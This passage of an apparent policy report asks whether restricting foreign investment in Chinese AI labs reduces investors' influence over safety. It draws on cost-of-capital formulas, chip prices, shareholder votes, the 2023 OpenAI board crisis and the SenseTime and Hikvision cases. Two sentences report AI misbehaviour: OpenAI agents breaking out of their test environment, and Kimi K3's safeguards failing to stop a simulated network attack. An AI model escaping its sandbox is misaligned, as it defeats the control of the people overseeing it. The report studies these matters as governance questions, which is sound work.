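DeepSeek's new investors can also make introductions, at least inside China. They include the memory-chip maker CXMT, the state-owned chip manufacturer SMIC, two telecoms operators, and makers of phones and cars. A lab that is short of chips may gain more from knowing SMIC than from knowing a partner at a Californian fund. Some of the old American networks have also survived under new ownership. HSG, which backed Manus, was the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia until the two separated, and its partners kept their contacts.

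American investors' contacts and introductions were probably most valuable to young companies that wanted to sell abroad, and those are the companies for which state funds are least likely to replace them. The loss might also matter for safety, because the same contacts could have put a startup in touch with foreign testers. This doesn't establish that investors ever made such introductions.

### What selling listed shares does to a firm

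An American ban could also cover listed shares, as the ban on military-linked companies already does. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen worked out what happens to a company when a group of investors refuses to hold its shares. They modeled funds that avoid companies on ethical grounds, but the mathematics is the same if a government forces the investors out.

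When investors sell shares to each other, the company neither receives nor loses any money. Selling can hurt it only by raising its cost of capital, the return investors demand to buy new shares. If one group leaves, the remaining investors have to hold more of the company, and they want a higher return for the added risk. But much of that risk is shared with the rest of the stock market, and they can offset that part by holding a little less of everything else, so they need compensation only for the risk specific to the company.

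In a slightly generalised form, the result is:

extra return = P × v × w × (1 − ρ²) × b / (1 − b)

Investors demand an extra return P for holding the whole stock market instead of a safe asset. The targeted shares make up a fraction w of the market's total value, and their returns have a correlation ρ with those of all other shares. Their variance, a measure of how much their price swings, is v times the market's. The ban shuts out a fraction b of investors' wealth.

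Take Zhipu and MiniMax. At the price of its September sale Zhipu was worth about $45 billion, and MiniMax was worth about $12 billion in July, so together they made up less than 0.05% of the world's listed shares. Suppose a ban shuts out 40% of the world's investors by wealth. Suppose also that P is 5%, that the two companies' shares are four times as volatile as the market (which makes v 16), and that ρ is 0.5:

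0.05 × 16 × 0.0005 × 0.75 × (0.4 / 0.6) = 0.0002

The two companies would have to offer investors an extra return of 0.02 percentage points a year. On the HK$15.7 billion of shares that Zhipu sold in September, that comes to about HK$3 million (about $400,000) a year. Even if the ban shut out 90% of the world's wealth, the extra return would be only 0.27 percentage points.

The effect is small because the companies are a tiny part of what the remaining investors own. Berk and van Binsbergen similarly found that ethical divestment has too small an effect to change what companies decide to build. They also could not detect an effect on companies whose ethical rating had changed. They concluded that investors who want a company to change should keep their shares and use their votes.

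The formula describes the return that investors demand once everyone has adjusted, but a rush of selling can push prices down further in the short run, particularly for young companies. MiniMax's share price fell 18% on 9 July, the first day on which many of its early shareholders were free to sell. Yet the company raised its HK$16 billion the next morning, at about 10% below the closing price. Zhipu sold shares at HK$1,588 each in July but only HK$714 in September, so it had to issue more than twice as many shares for each dollar raised. A sudden American ban could cause a similar fall in a company's share price, but the company would probably still find buyers for new shares.

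Early venture funding differs from trading in listed shares because the money goes to the startup itself, so the startup loses it directly when an investor refuses. Only a few funds may understand the technology well enough to lead the round, and each would take a large stake rather than a tiny position in a global portfolio. If the only fund willing to lead has to withdraw, the startup may raise nothing, a possibility that formulas for listed shares don't cover. Paine's findings are consistent with this, since the startups in that study were private and depended on small groups of investors who knew each other. A ban on venture deals could therefore seriously harm an unknown startup, even though a ban on buying listed shares would have very little effect on Zhipu.

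### Are Chinese labs short of money or chips?

Even when American money is hard to replace, losing it slows a lab only if the lab is short of money. In 2026, the leading Chinese developers seem to have been limited more by computing power than by money.

DeepSeek doubled the target for its second round during fundraising, partly because of the price of Nvidia servers. Two people familiar with the matter told The Information that the price of a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months of fundraising. Zhidongxi reported that this was more than five times the price in most other countries. American export controls on advanced chips and a worldwide memory shortage both contributed to the price.

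If DeepSeek spent its whole 105.5 billion yuan on these servers, it would get about 56,000 chips at the old price and about 44,000 at the new one. Making up the difference would take another 28 billion yuan, roughly what all its state-owned investors put into the round. At a fifth of the new price, the same money would buy more than 220,000 chips. That many would cost over 500 billion yuan at Chinese prices, not far short of the value of the entire company. DeepSeek won't spend everything on one kind of server, and it can also use Chinese chips, but access to normal prices would clearly help it more than any plausible new investor.

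The $100 million that a hypothetical American fund might have put into Moonshot would buy about 280 chips at the Chinese price, compared with around 1,400 elsewhere. Chip controls therefore make investment restrictions less effective, because each dollar a lab loses would have bought little computing power. A lab paying five times the normal price does run out of money sooner, as supporters of the restrictions might point out, but so far investors have been willing to cover the higher price.

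The two limits aren't completely separate, since enough money can sometimes buy a way around the controls. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. If the accusation is right, capital still buys computing power, but less of it per dollar. Caixin's *MiniMax完成160亿港元融资 创始人称实现AGI前不再领取薪酬* (2026) reports that MiniMax planned to spend 80% of what it raised in July on AI infrastructure and model development, so cutting such a lab's funding would mostly reduce its computing power.

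Tests of Kimi K3 show that plentiful money hasn't closed the gap with the United States, at least in hacking. British and American government testers had it try to break into a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attacking. The gap may be due to a shortage of chips, or to differences in training data or expertise.

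Chinese researchers have also acted as if they were short of computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the chip controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. Chinese developers also turned to openly published models. Around major American policy announcements, their copying of language-model projects for modification rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with a rise of 0.012 for American developers.

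Those patterns don't prove that the controls caused the shift, and Beijing was promoting open-source software years earlier. But if scarcity does push Chinese labs towards open models, the controls have a drawback, because outsiders lose most of their influence over a model once its weights are public. Investment restrictions alone are less likely to have this effect, since the leading labs aren't short of money.

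Capital could become the tighter limit later. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a lab that spends $5 billion on training in 2026 would need between $20 billion and $61 billion in 2028. Tencent and China Mobile might not keep funding such increases, particularly if AI shares have fallen by then. A large pool of foreign capital would then be much harder to replace, and a lab that needed it would have more reason to listen to the investors offering it.

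## Do investors use their position to make AI firms safer?

So far, investors have mostly not used their position to make AI firms safer. They have persuaded technology companies to publish more about how those companies use AI, but they have seldom asked about dangerous capabilities. In the best-known fight over who should run an AI lab, the investors backed the chief executive whom the board had fired. There is no well-known case of a foreign investor changing how a Chinese lab tests or releases its most capable models.

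### When voting beats selling

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman pointed out that exit (leaving) can weaken voice (complaining). Parents who care a lot about education are often the first to take their children out of a bad state school, and the school then loses the people most likely to complain. Similarly, a fund with strict safety standards would probably sell its stake in a careless AI lab early or never buy one, which could leave the lab with shareholders who don't object.

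The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two responses in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, a company does something that harms outsiders and could stop at some cost. If shareholders who object sell up, people who care less buy the shares at a slight discount and little changes, much as Berk and van Binsbergen found. If they stay and hold most of the votes, they can make the company stop. In simplified form, a shareholder votes to stop if:

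λ × (h − (1 − s) × c) > s × c

Here c is what stopping costs the company, h is the harm stopping prevents, and s is the fraction of the company the shareholder owns. The weight λ is how much the shareholder values a dollar of other people's money compared with a dollar of their own.

Suppose an AI firm could delay a model for a month of outside testing. The delay would cost the firm $100 million and spare the public $300 million of expected harm. A saver who owns 0.001% of the firm would lose $1,000, while everyone else would gain a net total of about $200 million. Even if the saver values other people's money at a thousandth of their own, that gain counts as $200,000, so the saver votes for the delay. A founder who owns 15% of the firm would lose $15 million. If the founder gives other people's money the same weight, the gain to others counts as only $215,000, so the founder votes against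 the delay. To vote for it, the founder would have to care about other people roughly seventy times as much as the saver does.

Investors are mainly likely to make a firm safer if most of the votes belong to people who have small stakes and care at least a little about everyone else. Many AI firms don't meet this condition. Founders often control the votes, and in a private lab the outside investors with the most influence are venture funds with a lot of money in one company. If a delay cost the lab $100 million, a fund that owned a tenth of it would lose $10 million. The investors best placed to demand more testing are therefore often the ones who would lose the most money from it.

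### What investors ask for

In April 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a study of institutional investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. Participants in the study's roundtables discussed what aims and actions investors could pursue on AI and what would help them. Because these questions are about future action, the study is better evidence that investors are interested in acting than that they have changed any firm.

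The best record of what investors have done comes from a coalition launched in 2022 by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies. The alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management and had contacted 76 large technology companies about ethical AI. Fifty-two replied, counting bare acknowledgements, and 31 agreed to meet.

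At first the investors asked companies only to publish AI principles. Since 2024 they have also asked for clear board-level responsibility, published assessments of how AI affects human rights, and evidence of effective red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). In their view, an ideal company would also have a committee that could veto an AI product. The requests for red teaming and a veto committee come close to the kind of safety leverage this report examines. But the coalition's main concerns are discrimination, privacy and surveillance, and its list of questions doesn't cover whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or how a lab protects its model weights.

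The coalition reports that 19 of the first 44 companies it targeted published their first AI principles within a year and a half. That count looks a little generous. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) says the outreach helped push 14 companies to publish. The alliance had only just begun to assess the other five, and four of them are missing from its later list of every company the investors tried to reach.

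Even 14 would be a respectable result, and some companies privately told the coalition that its pressure had led them to act, or to act sooner. But OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the campaign began, and many companies would have written AI principles around then anyway.

Adopting principles also requires little of a company. Of the 52 companies that had principles in September 2023, only eight clearly showed how they put them into practice. Companies can also rewrite their principles, as Google did in 2025 when it replaced a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance with a general commitment to develop AI responsibly (Nolan 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*).

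Microsoft is a better example of investor influence. When a group of its shareholders worried that government agencies were using its products to abuse human rights, the company agreed to an investigation by outside lawyers and published their findings. It was also the only one of the five largest technology companies to engage actively with the coalition, and it let investors talk to its chief responsible AI officer.

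Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta offered these investors little or nothing. Several smaller companies replied that the risks of AI were not material to their business, including some that advertised AI features on their websites. At other companies, investor relations staff handled the conversation and could keep shareholders away from the people who knew the answers. An investor with a board seat wouldn't have that problem, but these investors hold listed shares without board seats.

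### Votes that founders decide

Shareholders who get no answer can put a proposal to a vote. The most prominent AI vote of 2026 was at Alphabet, Google's parent company, on 5 June. More than 40 investors, led by the American firm Zevin Asset Management, asked for a report on how gaps in Alphabet's oversight could let governments use its products for surveillance, censorship or targeting. They cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Zevin's director of sustainable investing told Nolan that the investors wanted to know whether Google could see how a government used its AI after the sale, and whether Google would intervene if it found misuse.

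Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, backed the proposal against management's wishes, but the proposal got 6% of the vote. Alphabet replied that it already had a strong framework for privacy and security. Other investors opposed the proposal because they thought it singled out Israel.

The table shows how that proposal and others did at Alphabet and Meta in 2026. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Meta's vote counts come from its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and *Meta AGM Results*, by corpgov, re-estimates them without Mark Zuckerberg's votes. The Alphabet estimate removes all the shares that carry ten votes each, most of which belong to Larry Page and Sergey Brin. It assumes that the holders of those shares always voted with the board.

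| Proposal | Company | Support | Estimated support without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data privacy and government use (backed by Norway's fund) | Alphabet | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on the data used to train AI | Alphabet | 12.2% | 37.6% |
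| Report on the data used to train AI | Meta | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | Meta | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| One vote for every share | Alphabet | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| One vote for every share | Meta | 26.5% | 85.2% |

Founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet but own less than 20% of either company's economic value, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). If every other shareholder at Meta had voted for a proposal, it would have received 39.2% of the votes and failed. The last two rows show that outside shareholders would like to change the founders' voting control, but they need the founders' votes. DeepSeek's founder reportedly gave private investors no votes.

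Founder control isn't the only obstacle. None of the AI proposals in the table would have passed even without the founders' votes. Apple has no special class of founders' shares, but a 2024 request there for more transparency about AI got only 37.5% of the vote, Sustainable Investor reported. Of the 18 AI proposals that Majority Action counted as going to a vote in 2025, eight won more than 20% of the independent vote and five won more than 30%. A board may take notice when a third of its independent shareholders object, but the theory depends on winning a majority, and no AI proposal has done so.

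Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has also fallen, from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Glass Lewis, which advises institutions on how to vote, thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Some proposals clearly failed that test, such as a request for Amazon to set up an AI advisory council for workers, which got 0.001% of the vote.

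It may also be getting harder for shareholders to put a proposal to a vote. In the 2026 season, the US securities regulator stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. None of the seven proposals Amazon wanted to exclude that season went to a vote, compared with four of the twelve it tried to exclude in 2025.

Very little of this shareholder activity concerns the most dangerous capabilities. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists topics ranging from child safety and targeted advertising to water use and weapons development, but not testing models before release or protecting their weights from theft. Shareholders could ask for either. A proposal for outside testing of dangerous models might win more votes than one about an advisory council, but nobody knows because the big votes so far have been on other topics.

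Foreign shareholders also take part, including Norway's fund and the two Canadian groups that filed the Alphabet proposals on misinformation and the audit committee. They can do so because the United States lets foreigners buy listed shares and vote them. The votes show that foreign investors can use their shares to press AI firms, but because the proposals failed, they are little evidence of how much that pressure can achieve.

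### Do investors want safety?

The claim that restrictions destroy a useful channel of influence assumes that investors would use it to make AI safer, but they might prefer faster development. One person told Sustainable Investor that institutions were much more likely to press companies to adopt AI than to govern it well. *Who Can Say No?* goes further and claims that financial markets "have priced speed, not risk". It cites an estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such large commitments has to keep its revenue growing, and its investors would lose heavily from a long pause. This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't show that any investor has told a lab to hurry.

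The American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board, and shareholders re-elected him in May 2026 with about 96% of the votes.

The closest thing to a direct test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and the directors owed no duty to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat. According to press reports at the time, Microsoft and several venture firms pushed for Altman's return. Microsoft also offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. Gioino (2026) writes in *Harvard Law* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened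 to leave for Microsoft, and that the board gave in. Altman returned, and the directors most concerned about safety left.

The investors won without a vote because they could offer the staff jobs elsewhere. Employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and depended on the company staying intact. It is less clear that the outcome was bad for safety. The board accused Altman of not being candid with it, and Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days, said the firing was not over any specific disagreement about safety. Still, the investors chose a chief executive they trusted to build the business over a board with a safety mission. The investors who mattered were American, so the episode is evidence about investors in general but not about foreign ones in particular.

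The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter discuss the case in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a study of what they call mission guardians, people inside a for-profit company who can override its investors to protect a social mission. They found only three companies that had tried this arrangement. At the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, independent directors decided in 2021 to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee, over the objections of its foreign owner, Unilever. Unilever lost billions in market value, then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. At OpenAI, the guardians lost their seats and the man they had removed came back. Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases the guardians hurt the investors and got the opposite of what they wanted.

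At Anthropic, the third company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can nominate a majority of directors, but a large enough majority of investors can abolish the trust and remove the directors it chose. Fried likes this arrangement because guardians who fear dismissal will compromise. At OpenAI, a foundation still appoints every director and can veto decisions on safety grounds. Fried worries about how future directors might use that power.

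Investors' power to abolish the trust protects safety if they are more cautious than the guardians. But they seem likely to be less cautious, since they bear the cost of a delay and the public gets most of the benefit. In that case, the trust can insist on safety only as far as investors will tolerate. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, and a listing would bring in shareholders who may care about the mission much less than its early backers did. However, three companies are a small sample, and one of them is an ice cream company, not an AI firm.

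Labs can also become more open without much help from investors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access on the same terms as employees, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Agents at OpenAI had recently broken out of their test environment, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *Who Can Say No?* recounts these events but mentions no shareholder pressure.

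### Gulf money and "soft power"

Amodei has also described how the need for foreign investment can affect a lab's decisions. In a leaked July 2025 message to Anthropic's staff, he explained why the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, though it had turned down Saudi money the year before on national security grounds. He wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He admitted that the decision would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying he was "not thrilled about it".

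Amodei wanted the investments to be "purely financial", so that the investors would gain no leverage. But he thought the hope of money in later rounds could still give them "some soft power" and make their wishes harder to refuse (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to other requests.

The memo is unusually good evidence that the head of a leading lab thought a foreign investor with no votes and no board seat could still influence the company, as long as the company expected to need more money. That supports critics of restriction, who say that investment brings influence. It also gives governments less reason to rely on limiting an investor's formal rights. CFIUS can keep a foreign fund off the board and away from technical information, but it can't stop the company's executives from considering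 whether the fund will invest again.

The memo offers critics less support on the direction of that influence. Amodei didn't expect Gulf funds to demand more testing. He feared that they would want things Anthropic should refuse, and that a lab that refused would fall behind competitors more willing to agree. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's next funding round in September 2025, and there is no public sign that it asked the company to do more or less on safety.

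In 2026, the leading Chinese labs had so many other eager investors that an American fund would have had little of this soft power over them.

### Foreign investors at Chinese AI firms

The closest documented case of foreign investors influencing a Chinese AI developer involves Tencent, which makes WeChat and its own large language models. EOS, part of the American asset manager Federated Hermes, talks to companies on behalf of institutional shareholders. According to Federated Hermes' *Tencent case study* (2023), EOS first raised AI ethics with Tencent in January 2019 and later recommended that it adopt principles for using AI. Tencent published a report on explainable AI in 2021, which EOS calls the first of its kind in China, and a policy on AI data security in 2023.

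It is hard to tell how much EOS contributed to this. The outcomes it lists include changes to Tencent's privacy policies in 2018, before the first meeting described in the case study. China also adopted its first comprehensive privacy law in 2021, and Tencent told EOS that it was preparing to comply. Tencent checked the case study before publication, which makes the facts more reliable but probably made a harsh verdict less likely. EOS also asked Tencent to publish regular reports on government demands for user data, which Chinese law did not require, and Tencent did not publish them.

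The case of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, shows more clearly that foreign shareholders can get results, though it may take years. EOS complained in 2016 that too few of Alibaba's directors were independent. It recommended a vote against the founder's re-election in 2017, issued a public statement in 2018 and wrote to the board in 2019. In 2021 half the board was independent, and Alibaba had appointed someone to deal with shareholders on such matters. But Federated Hermes' *Alibaba* (2022) lists the ethical use of AI among the subjects on which EOS was still asking for more information.

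This fairly ordinary board change took five years, while Moonshot went from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 in one. A shareholder who needed five years to win a testing requirement would get it several model generations too late, though it might still be useful for later models.

Chinese companies seem about as willing as others to respond to these approaches. Of the nine that the World Benchmarking Alliance's investors contacted, six replied, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. That is about the same rate as for all 76 companies, and the alliance found Alibaba and Tencent more responsive than most of the American giants. Foreign investors can still buy shares in both firms on the stock market, so the restrictions on venture deals don't prevent this kind of engagement.

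None of it concerns frontier safety, meaning the handling of the most capable models and their most serious risks. The best-known case of an investor setting security terms for a foreign AI firm is Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 of Abu Dhabi, where the US government backed the terms. There is no comparable case at a Chinese lab. An investor may have persuaded a founder privately, though, and neither would have had much reason to announce it.

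Zhipu looks at first like a possible exception. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a framework explaining what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. At the end of that month, the press reported that Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, had joined a funding round of about $400 million in Zhipu.

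The timing is very little evidence that Prosperity7 influenced Zhipu's decision to sign. The British and South Korean governments organised the commitments, and there is no evidence that the Saudi fund took an interest in them. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, 01.AI, signed later, so Chinese developers evidently didn't need a Saudi backer to sign. Zhipu then failed to publish its framework by the February 2025 deadline, which would have been the obvious time for Prosperity7 to press for it if the fund cared about the promise.

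Government influence explains Chinese labs' safety commitments better than investor pressure does. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to red-team their models and to be more open about safety. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, much like those Western labs use. These steps came around the time of summits and official initiatives rather than funding rounds.

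Regulation explains much of what the companies do from day to day. Since August 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Most of the regulation concerns the content of model outputs, especially about politics. But official guidance in 2025 also covered misuse and loss of control, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added AI safety to the law.

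Scientific peers may also have influence. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, submitted a paper on its R1 model to the journal *Nature*, reviewers asked for more about safety, and the version published in September 2025 disclosed more about the lab's safety testing. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time, and no foreign shareholder has demonstrably achieved as much. The reviewers had influence because DeepSeek wanted to be published and they could withhold their approval until they were satisfied. An investor could have similar influence, but only if the lab wanted its money as much as DeepSeek wanted publication.

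### When investors lobby for the firm

A company can also gain influence over its investors' own government. American investors owned a large part of ByteDance when Congress began to consider forcing it to sell TikTok or leave the country. The trading firm Susquehanna held about 15%, and its co-founder Jeff Yass had a personal stake worth billions of dollars. Yass was also a major donor to the Club for Growth, a conservative group that opposed a ban.

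Donald Trump tried to ban TikTok as president in 2020. In March 2024, shortly after meeting Yass, he came out against a ban. Trump said TikTok hadn't come up at the meeting, and he had other reasons to change his mind, such as his dislike of Facebook and his popularity with TikTok's users. Congress passed the law anyway, but after Trump returned to office in 2025, he repeatedly delayed enforcing it. Under a deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept just under 20% of TikTok's American business.

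Nobody has shown that the investors caused any of this. But they had a strong financial reason to defend a Chinese company in Washington, and some had the money and contacts to do it well. ByteDance could hardly have hired such advocates itself.

An American fund with $100 million in Moonshot would similarly gain if Washington relaxed its chip controls and lose if Washington penalised companies for releasing powerful models openly. The fund might press Moonshot to test its models more carefully, but it would earn more by lobbying for Moonshot to get more chips. A ban on such investments prevents that probable lobbying, along with any pressure for safety the fund might apply from Moonshot's board.

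## What happened to firms' conduct when Western money left?

If Western investors restrain the firms they own, those firms should behave worse after the investors leave. The five cases below allow a rough test of this, because in each a Western investor or owner left and outsiders could see what the firm did next.

| Business | Western tie | How the tie ended | Who came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime, Chinese AI | Minority stakes held by Silver Lake, Fidelity, Qualcomm and others | US ban on investment, December 2021 | Chinese state-backed funds and companies |
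| Hikvision, Chinese surveillance cameras | Small listed stakes held by pension funds and asset managers | Some funds sold in 2020 | Unknown buyers on the Shenzhen exchange |
| Yandex, Russian search and AI | Dutch parent company listed in New York | Sale completed July 2024 | Yandex managers and Russian investors |
| Telenor Myanmar, mobile network | Full ownership by Norway's Telenor | Sale completed March 2022 | A Lebanese firm and a Burmese conglomerate |
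| Talisman's oil stake in Sudan | 25% of a consortium | Sale completed March 2003 | An Indian state company |

These cases are famous because they involved repression, war or a coup, so we can't use them to estimate how often conduct gets worse when investors leave. Quiet sales that change nothing rarely make the news. Three of the firms develop AI, but the complaints against them concern surveillance and censorship more than dangerous capabilities.

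### SenseTime's listing without Americans

By 2020, according to *Banned, But Not Broken* (Hawkins 2020), the shareholders of the facial-recognition firm SenseTime included Qualcomm, Silver Lake, Fidelity and the hedge fund Tiger Global. The US Commerce Department had put SenseTime on its Entity List in October 2019, saying that police used the firm's technology against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime denied this. The listing restricted exports to SenseTime but not investment in it, and none of these four investors seems to have left.

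Only Fidelity answered Hawkins's questions about this. It said it had continued to discuss Xinjiang with SenseTime and had "been assured of their strict compliance procedures". An assurance is a small result for engagement, although Fidelity may have asked for more in private.

SenseTime had already given up some of its most controversial business by then. In 2018 it sold its 49% stake in SenseNets, a joint venture with a video-processing company. Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, later found that SenseNets had exposed personal data online, including the locations of more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang. SenseTime also left a venture that analysed data for the Xinjiang police. Lau (2021) reports in *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment* that the company sold a 51% stake in a Xinjiang surveillance business about six months before the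 2019 blacklisting.

These sales are the best evidence that foreign ties moderated SenseTime's behaviour. The company had American shareholders and a research partnership with MIT, and it was working towards a stock-market listing, so it had a lot to lose from a scandal. But SenseTime gave only "business considerations" as its reason for selling SenseNets, and nobody has shown that an investor asked it to. Selling a stake in a surveillance venture also doesn't shut the venture down. A month before the blacklisting, SenseTime's chief executive said police were still using its technology, which they bought through third parties.

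On Friday 10 December 2021, the day SenseTime was due to price its shares, the US Treasury added it to the list of military-industrial companies in which Americans may not invest. SenseTime postponed the listing and refunded applicants. It reopened the sale ten days later with nine cornerstone investors who had committed about $512 million, according to *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors* (Lung and Li, 2021). The investors included the state-backed Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund, several Shanghai government funds and the carmaker SAIC.

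Yicai Global's *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors* reports that SenseTime dropped the overseas investors from its cornerstone group and relied entirely on Chinese ones. SenseTime began trading on 30 December, about two weeks late, and raised HK$5.78 billion (roughly $740 million). About 70% of that came from the cornerstone group, which had promised only $450 million before the ban. The company excluded Americans from the sale but maintained that US law still let them buy the shares afterwards.

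SenseTime has since moved away from the work that got it blacklisted. Its Smart City business, which sold camera systems to local governments, fell from a peak of 45.6% of revenue to less than 10% in the first half of 2024. According to The Bamboo Works, a news site that covers Chinese companies, this happened because Chinese governments cut their spending on security and surveillance, and SenseTime turned to generative AI instead. If that's right, SenseTime would probably have changed in the same way without the American ban, with Silver Lake and Fidelity still investing.

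By the first half of 2026, generative AI brought in 80% of SenseTime's revenue, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Computer vision, which includes the camera work, has started growing again, with revenue up 14% from a year earlier to 497 million yuan. So the move away from surveillance may partly reflect its smaller share of revenue rather than a drop in surveillance work.

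SenseTime has not had serious trouble raising money. In July 2025 it sold about 1.67 billion shares at HK$1.50 each to a firm owned by Infini Capital (MT Newswires, *SenseTime Completes Share Placement; Shares Slide 3%*, 2025). That December it arranged to sell another 1.75 billion (SenseTime, *Placing of New Class B Shares Under General Mandate*, 2025). In April 2026 it raised a further HK$3.23 billion through HSBC, according to Slaughter and May (2026), the law firm that advised the bank. The April price works out at HK$1.90 a share, about half the listing price, so SenseTime had to sell about twice as many shares to raise the same amount. The American ban may explain some of that fall, but SenseTime had also been losing money for years, and Alibaba, a Chinese shareholder not subject to the ban, cut its stake from 5.29% to 3.15% in 2023 (Biometric Update, *Prominent SenseTime investors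 sell shares*).

SenseTime made its first profit as a listed company, 617 million yuan, in the first half of 2026. That profit depended on gains in the value of companies it partly owns, and by its own adjusted measure it still lost 386 million yuan. SenseTime (2026) reported in November that revenue for the first nine months had risen 30.4%. It now publishes AI models openly and runs agents that work for hours on office tasks. If those models become dangerous, American shareholders will have little say in how SenseTime tests them, but there's no sign that they had much say when they were free to invest.

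### Hikvision's answers to its shareholders

Hikvision calls itself the world's largest maker of video surveillance equipment. In 2017 it won five contracts, worth 1.86 billion yuan (about $290 million), to build and run surveillance systems for local governments in Xinjiang. One, in Moyu county, called for around 35,000 cameras and for facial recognition at 967 mosques. Two of the five covered detention camps.

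Norway's sovereign wealth fund owned 0.32% of Hikvision at the end of 2018, a stake worth 954 million kroner. The fund's independent Council on Ethics can recommend selling a company's shares, and its correspondence with Hikvision is an unusually good record of how a Chinese AI firm answers a foreign shareholder. According to the council's *Recommendation to exclude Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co Ltd from investment* (2020), it wrote to Hikvision in September 2019 with specific questions about Xinjiang, and Hikvision answered none of them. The company said it had hired an American human rights lawyer to investigate, and that the investigation had found weaknesses in its compliance but no intent to break the law.

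A month after that letter, the United States put Hikvision on the Entity List, and the company became more defensive. In November the council sent it a draft recommendation to sell. Hikvision replied that the American sanctions were politically motivated and that it was wrong to think the company knew what was happening in the camps. But it had already told investors in May, before the sanctions, that it had to respect China's views on human rights, so the blacklisting probably wasn't what made it uncooperative.

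Other shareholders had no more success with Hikvision. The company promised the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension a report on its role in Xinjiang but never delivered it. The fund sold its shares, worth €2.3 million, in November 2020, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Danish pension fund AkademikerPension divests from Hikvision for human rights concerns* (2020). The British fund manager Aberdeen also said it had discussed the Uyghurs with the company, Citi Newsroom reports.

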